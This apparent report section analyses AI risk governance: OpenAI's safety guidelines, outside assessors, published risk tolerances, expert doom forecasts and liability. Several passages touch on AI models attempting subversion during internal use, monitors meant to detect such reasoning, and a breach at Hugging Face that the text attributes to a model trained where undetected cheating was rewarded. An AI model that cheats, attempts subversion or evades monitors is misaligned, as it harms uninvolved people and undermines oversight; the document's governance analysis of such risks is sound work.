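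The guidelines are stronger than the example rung on process. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the following rules:

- Another team member writes a dissent report looking for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to respond.
- A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
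- If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company starts a plan to pause all affected training.
- Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and the company publishes its findings after serious incidents.

A company could add most of these to a rung unchanged. The dissent report would be especially useful there, because its author could challenge a specific number or assumption, such as the 0.4 points or the assumption that the 540 attacks were independent.

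thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a sufficient safety case for a very advanced system. He also wants an attempt at misaligned behaviour to count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. For a rung, this would supply more data. If monitoring stops 95% of attempts, a company that records only the successes sees one event in every 20.

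OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will examine four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. A company could turn the claim about detection into a control threshold by planting examples of such reasoning and requiring its monitors to catch a minimum share.

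Without a written tolerance, the vetoes in OpenAI's guidelines create an implied one. Suppose three reviewers would accept yearly risks of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 100,000, and each vetoes any run above their own limit. The company's tolerance is then 1 in 100,000. If the most cautious reviewer leaves and the successor would accept 1 in 1,000, the company's tolerance rises twentyfold to 1 in 5,000 without any change to the guidelines.

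## Deciding whether to publish the number

A written tolerance would stop a company's limit from changing whenever a reviewer left, but the company would still have to decide who sees the number and what happens when an estimate exceeds it. It has four options:

- It can have no number and argue in words that each model is safe enough, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in public.
- It can set a number but use it only internally, or only to decide where its capability thresholds go. Koessler and colleagues recommended a version of this in 2024.
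- It can publish a goal that guides decisions without settling them, as the US nuclear regulator did in 1986. SaferAI's complaint that companies hide their reasoning and MIRI's that they never state the risk they accept both point at least this far.
- It can accept a binding limit, which blocks the release of any model with a higher estimated risk.

Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that thresholds should be enforceable (1.46 on a scale from −2 to 2), but were undecided about whether they had to be numbers. Almost a third (32.2%) neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative, the largest neutral share for any of the 98 statements. They agreed most strongly, at 1.56, that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. Outsiders can check a list of controls without a number, but to check a claim that the remaining risk is acceptable,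 they need to know what "acceptable" means.

### Setting a limit but steering by capability

Koessler and colleagues consider risk limits more principled than capability limits but harder to evaluate reliably, so they want companies to use risk limits mainly to set the capability thresholds that guide most decisions. In the last section's example, a company that tolerates a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year and can show a tenfold cut in risk would set its next biological threshold at a 10-point rise in novices' success. Its staff would then only have to test for that rise.

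A company has good reasons to start by setting a limit on risk. The limit ties the threshold to the harm people care about instead of a test score. The company can apply the same limit to biology and cyberattacks and see which has the weaker protection. Setting the limit before the test results arrive makes it harder to rationalize a release. The company can also replace a safeguard or an outdated benchmark without having to decide again how much risk is too much.

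Using estimates only to set thresholds also means that a doubtful estimate doesn't decide each release. But if the estimate is ten times too low, the threshold will be wrong for every model until someone revises it. And if the company doesn't publish the limit, outsiders can't tell whether the thresholds follow from it.

Companies may be less keen on this approach than others are. The survey's statement that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds scored −0.08 among people from the private sector and 0.70 among everyone else. Only about 25 respondents came from the private sector, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.36 to 1.2 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

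Koessler and colleagues expected their advice to change. They wrote that risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct role if estimates become more reliable, and that regulators are the most legitimate people to set them. A year later, the Oxford memo by Caputo and 14 co-authors, including Schuett, went further. It recommends numerical estimates wherever modelling is possible, and scenarios where the error bars are too large. Tiers based on capability, which was the main basis for decisions in 2024, are the last resort for cases where even scenarios don't work. The memo reports on a meeting of experts, so it is weak evidence of any one author's views.

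Koessler and colleagues' account of discussions at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris stays closer to the original position. Participants thought thresholds were useful when someone can assess a model against them, and noted that both governments and developers can assess capabilities. Some also pointed out that people began discussing thresholds for nuclear power when it was still new. Neither Koessler nor Anderljung appears to have withdrawn the 2024 recommendation.

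### Whether the estimates are reliable enough

The usual objection to publishing a number is that nobody can estimate these risks well enough to compare them with a limit. Experts disagree a great deal about the worst outcomes. In 2023, nine expert forecasters put the chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). In another study, 89 superforecasters and other experts gave a 2.1% chance that an AI catastrophe kills at least a tenth of the population by 2100, and a 0.38% chance of extinction.

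These figures cover different outcomes and periods, which exaggerates the gap. If the risk is the same every year, 30.5% by 2200 is about 0.2% a year for killing most of humanity. The other study's figures are about 0.03% a year for killing a tenth of humanity and 0.005% for killing everyone. Killing most of humanity falls between those two outcomes, so the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of somewhere between 7 and 40. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, told The Irish Times that the predictions vary so much "because we are clueless".

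AI researchers disagree too. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of them put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. That 25-fold spread is narrower than the 200-fold spread among epidemic forecasters, but this doesn't show that AI researchers know more about extinction than biosecurity experts know about epidemics, because people who have read the same arguments can agree on a guess.

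Estimates also change with the panel, the question or the inputs. The two epidemic panels gave estimates that differed fivefold for roughly the same situation, but both the people and the wording changed, so we can't tell which mattered more. Counting extra attacks more than doubled the added risk calculated from Righetti's inputs.

The same panels have a poor record of forecasting AI progress. The first panel expected models to take longer than they did to match virologists on a written test, and the second overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory. Because these errors are in opposite directions, no single correction would fix the forecasts.

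The objection is serious, but uncertainty only blocks a decision when the range of estimates includes the limit. In the influenza scenario, AI without protections adds about 0.95 percentage points a year. If the limit were 0.02 points, that estimate would have to be almost 50 times too high for an unprotected release to meet it. With protections, AI adds between 0 and 0.2 points, which could be comfortably within the limit or ten times the limit. The forecasts are good enough to reject releasing such a model without safeguards, but not to show that the safeguards are sufficient. For the unclear cases, a company needs a rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt, such as using the forecast that only a quarter of the panel exceeded.

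### Doom figures and specific pathways

Much of the public argument about AI risk estimates is about a different kind of number, "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe or kill everyone. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives the example of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

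In November 2026, two long-standing advocates of technological progress argued against this way of talking in an essay in Breakthrough Journal. They say they have no special expertise in AI, but have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic claims. They reject the probability of doom, and they reject extinction as the test of whether AI is safe, since a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if people survived it. They also think "misalignment" is incoherent, because people apply it both to a model that follows instructions to make a bioweapon and to one that ignores instructions and hacks a website.

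They accept that criminals, governments and other groups could do terrible damage with AI. They want people to examine the actual pathways to catastrophe, and the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking claims. They expect that new risks will usually resemble old ones, and that useful precautions will be more readily available than either side supposes.

Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk is close to what the critics ask for. It concerns a familiar threat, a reader can dispute each of its six inputs, and one input covers an existing precaution, the screening of DNA orders. But their criticism still partly applies. The share of people who would try to start an epidemic, 3 in 100 million, rests on little evidence, and multiplying it by better figures doesn't make it more reliable. The critics also consider many catastrophe and extinction scenarios speculative at best.

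Their objection about misalignment is weaker against safeguard ladders, because Anthropic's, for example, treats misuse and misaligned models separately. They are right that the well-known incidents involved models in training or testing, but the breach at Hugging Face affected an outside company, so a failed test can harm people who had no part in it. They attribute that breach to four conditions: training had rewarded cheating that went undetected, the tasks were impossible, the test environment was poorly secured, and OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards. A reviewer could estimate how often each condition occurs without deciding whether the model had motives.

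*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reposted by AI as Normal Technology, makes a narrower case. Its two writers think that extinction figures turn vague intuitions into a "facade of quantification", because no validated method produces them. They don't object to forecasting in general, and one advises an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. They add that a government has to be able to explain the estimates behind its policies, especially costly ones. That is a strong argument against a binding limit based on a figure nobody can explain, and it also applies to a company that exposes the public to a risk it can't explain.

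Some forecasts can be tested on smaller disasters. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI kills that tenth at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Spread evenly, the second figure is at most about 2% a decade. Hubinger's figure is nearly five times that, for a much more extreme outcome.

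People can check a forecast of smaller losses by counting the losses that occur. Suppose the forecasters expected an average of one billion-pound loss every five years and four happened in the first five. If the forecast were right, the chance of four or more would be only 2%, so the forecast would probably be wrong. Their forecast for the largest disasters might still be right, since those could have different causes, but it would deserve less trust.

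### False precision

A figure such as 0.3% looks more exact than the evidence behind it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or decide where to spend money. Those comparisons are among the main reasons for having a number.

Stelling and colleagues found that one company's framework multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to get a risk score from 1 to 64. The company shows a risk falling from 49 to 5 once it adds safeguards, but doesn't explain how it got either score or why 5 is acceptable. The safeguards may not have removed nine-tenths of the risk, because a score built from ratings doesn't have to rise in proportion to the danger.

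A company that publishes a number should give a range, the evidence for each input and the rule for comparing the range with the limit. For example, it could report that its model adds between 0.001 and 0.2 percentage points of risk a year against a limit of 0.02, so the risk could be anywhere from a twentieth of the limit to ten times the limit. Readers would learn much more from this than from the word "acceptable", and they would be unlikely to mistake it for a precise measurement.

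Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* cites Keller and Modarres on nuclear power, where estimating risk made operators "write down all of the assumptions involved in reactor operation". Reviewers could then challenge a particular data source or assumption. A company could write down its assumptions without calculating a risk from them, but it would have less reason to notice a missing one.

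### Dangers nobody thought of

A risk estimate includes only the scenarios that someone has listed. Caputo and colleagues expect advanced AI to bring "unknown unknown" risks, and an estimate that covered only released models would have left out the July breach.

Like a numerical estimate, a safety case in words leaves out dangers its writers haven't imagined. The main danger of a number is that people may treat the total as complete. The US nuclear regulator deals with this by requiring several layers of protection even when the calculated risk is tiny, and an AI company could do the same.

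The company could also measure part of the gap by having staff record, after each near miss, whether the risk model already contained that kind of failure. If 15 of 20 near misses matched a listed scenario, the company could raise its risk estimate by a third to cover the rest. The correction would be crude, and it would miss disasters that aren't preceded by near misses.

### Estimates that bend to fit the limit

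A company that has to stay below a number has a motive to produce a low estimate. The experts in the survey worried about this, and acknowledged that a company might understate its risks unintentionally. In the most worrying precedent, while Congress was withholding the money to build the Kansas animal laboratory, the lab's estimated risk fell about 1,100-fold, partly because of assumptions that reviewers found questionable.

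But the reviewers could see those assumptions because the assessors had to write them down. A standard such as "sufficiently minimize" is easier to relax than a number, because a company can do it without changing the text.

Some rules would make it harder for a company to manipulate its risk estimates. People outside the company could estimate the inputs it has most reason to distort, such as the number of likely attackers and the strength of the safeguards. The company could also publish every estimate, including those for models it held back. If ten releases in a row came in at between 80% and 100% of the limit, reviewers should suspect that someone had adjusted the inputs to stay under it.

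### Lawsuits and public anger

A company that published a tolerance of 1 in 5,000 a year for an epidemic killing 100,000 people would be accepting 20 expected deaths a year, and the press would report it that way. Ford got similar publicity in 1977, when a cost-benefit analysis it had prepared for regulators became public. The analysis valued a life at about $200,000 and helped make the Ford Pinto a symbol of corporate callousness. Few people noticed that the analysis covered rollovers, not the rear-end collisions for which the Pinto became notorious.

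AI risk figures have also alarmed the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported an online panic in September, after millions of people learned that leading researchers discuss odds of 10% or 20% for an AI catastrophe. Those figures were individuals' beliefs about the danger, and a company stating how much danger it would accept might cause more anger.

The legal worry is also reasonable. California can fine developers that violate their own frameworks, and a breach of a numerical limit is easier to prove than a breach of "acceptable levels". A lawyer would probably advise the company to keep the vaguer words.

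Keeping the number secret gives a company limited protection. The Ford analysis did its damage as a document the public hadn't expected to see, and a court could order an AI company to hand over its unpublished risk tolerance after a disaster. British and American regulators have published tolerances for deaths for decades and explained where the figures came from. Unlike companies, regulators don't profit from the risk, so a company would do better to adopt a figure proposed by a public body than to announce its own.

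It also looks odd for companies not to publish the limit when their executives already talk about the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that leaders at several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had spoken more openly about existential risk but had not turned this into quantitative safety plans.

### When rivals have no limit

Suppose five developers each add 0.1 percentage points of risk a year and one of them cuts its contribution to 0.02. If the risks add up, the total falls from 0.5 to 0.42 percentage points, a reduction of 16%. This reduction is more likely to hold for misaligned AI than for misuse, where attackers can switch to another company's model.

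In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) see the wider problem as thresholds that differ substantially between companies. Outsiders struggle to compare them or to verify that a model has crossed one, and without common minimums companies may compete by lowering their standards. A single company's number doesn't solve this, and a binding number might force that company to stop while careless rivals continue. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for dropping its old promise.

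Publishing a goal commits the company to less, because if it misses the goal it must explain itself but not necessarily stop. The company could also publish two figures, one that it would accept if every developer did the same and a looser one for now. Anthropic already separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, so this would only put numbers on the difference. Readers could then see how much extra risk the company attributes to competition, and a regulator would have a proposal to start from.

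### What each option needs

A safety case can be enough without a number when an argument rules out the danger. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recalls that in 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the reactions could not release energy faster than the atmosphere could lose it. No comparable physics limits what a language model's users will do, so an AI safety case usually leaves some risk. It then needs reviewers who can judge whether that risk is small enough and are free to reject the case.

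Such reviewers are scarce. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block negative findings. They add that few organisations have the expertise and computing power to test these models rigorously. OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors and Anthropic's external reviews are improvements, but Anthropic's reviewers have no vote on whether a model is released.

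The other options depend on how good the estimates are, which varies by domain. Caputo and colleagues consider cyberattacks the best place to start with numbers, because minor attacks should come before major ones and systems already collect incident reports. They think the severity of losing control of an AI is much harder to estimate.

| Option | What it needs | Does this hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
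| No number, argued safety cases | Independent reviewers who can reject the argument | Partly: outside reviewers exist, but their power is limited |
| A limit used to set capability thresholds | Rough estimates, and someone to revise the thresholds | Yes for biological misuse and common cyberattacks; no for misaligned AI |
| A published goal | Rough estimates with ranges, and reviewers free to publish criticism | Partly, for the same two kinds of harm |
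| A binding limit | Estimates that can settle close cases, a regulator able to check them, and the same rule for every developer | No, for a limit on the risk of disaster |

A binding limit on risk would be hardest to enforce when a company's risk was close to the limit, because companies would argue most there and the evidence would be least able to settle the dispute. American nuclear regulators decided against putting a single risk figure in Part 53 but did set a limit on radiation dose, which is easier to calculate. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a limit on something countable, such as two days of complete safeguard failure a year. An inspector with legal access to a company's logs could check whether it had stayed within that limit.
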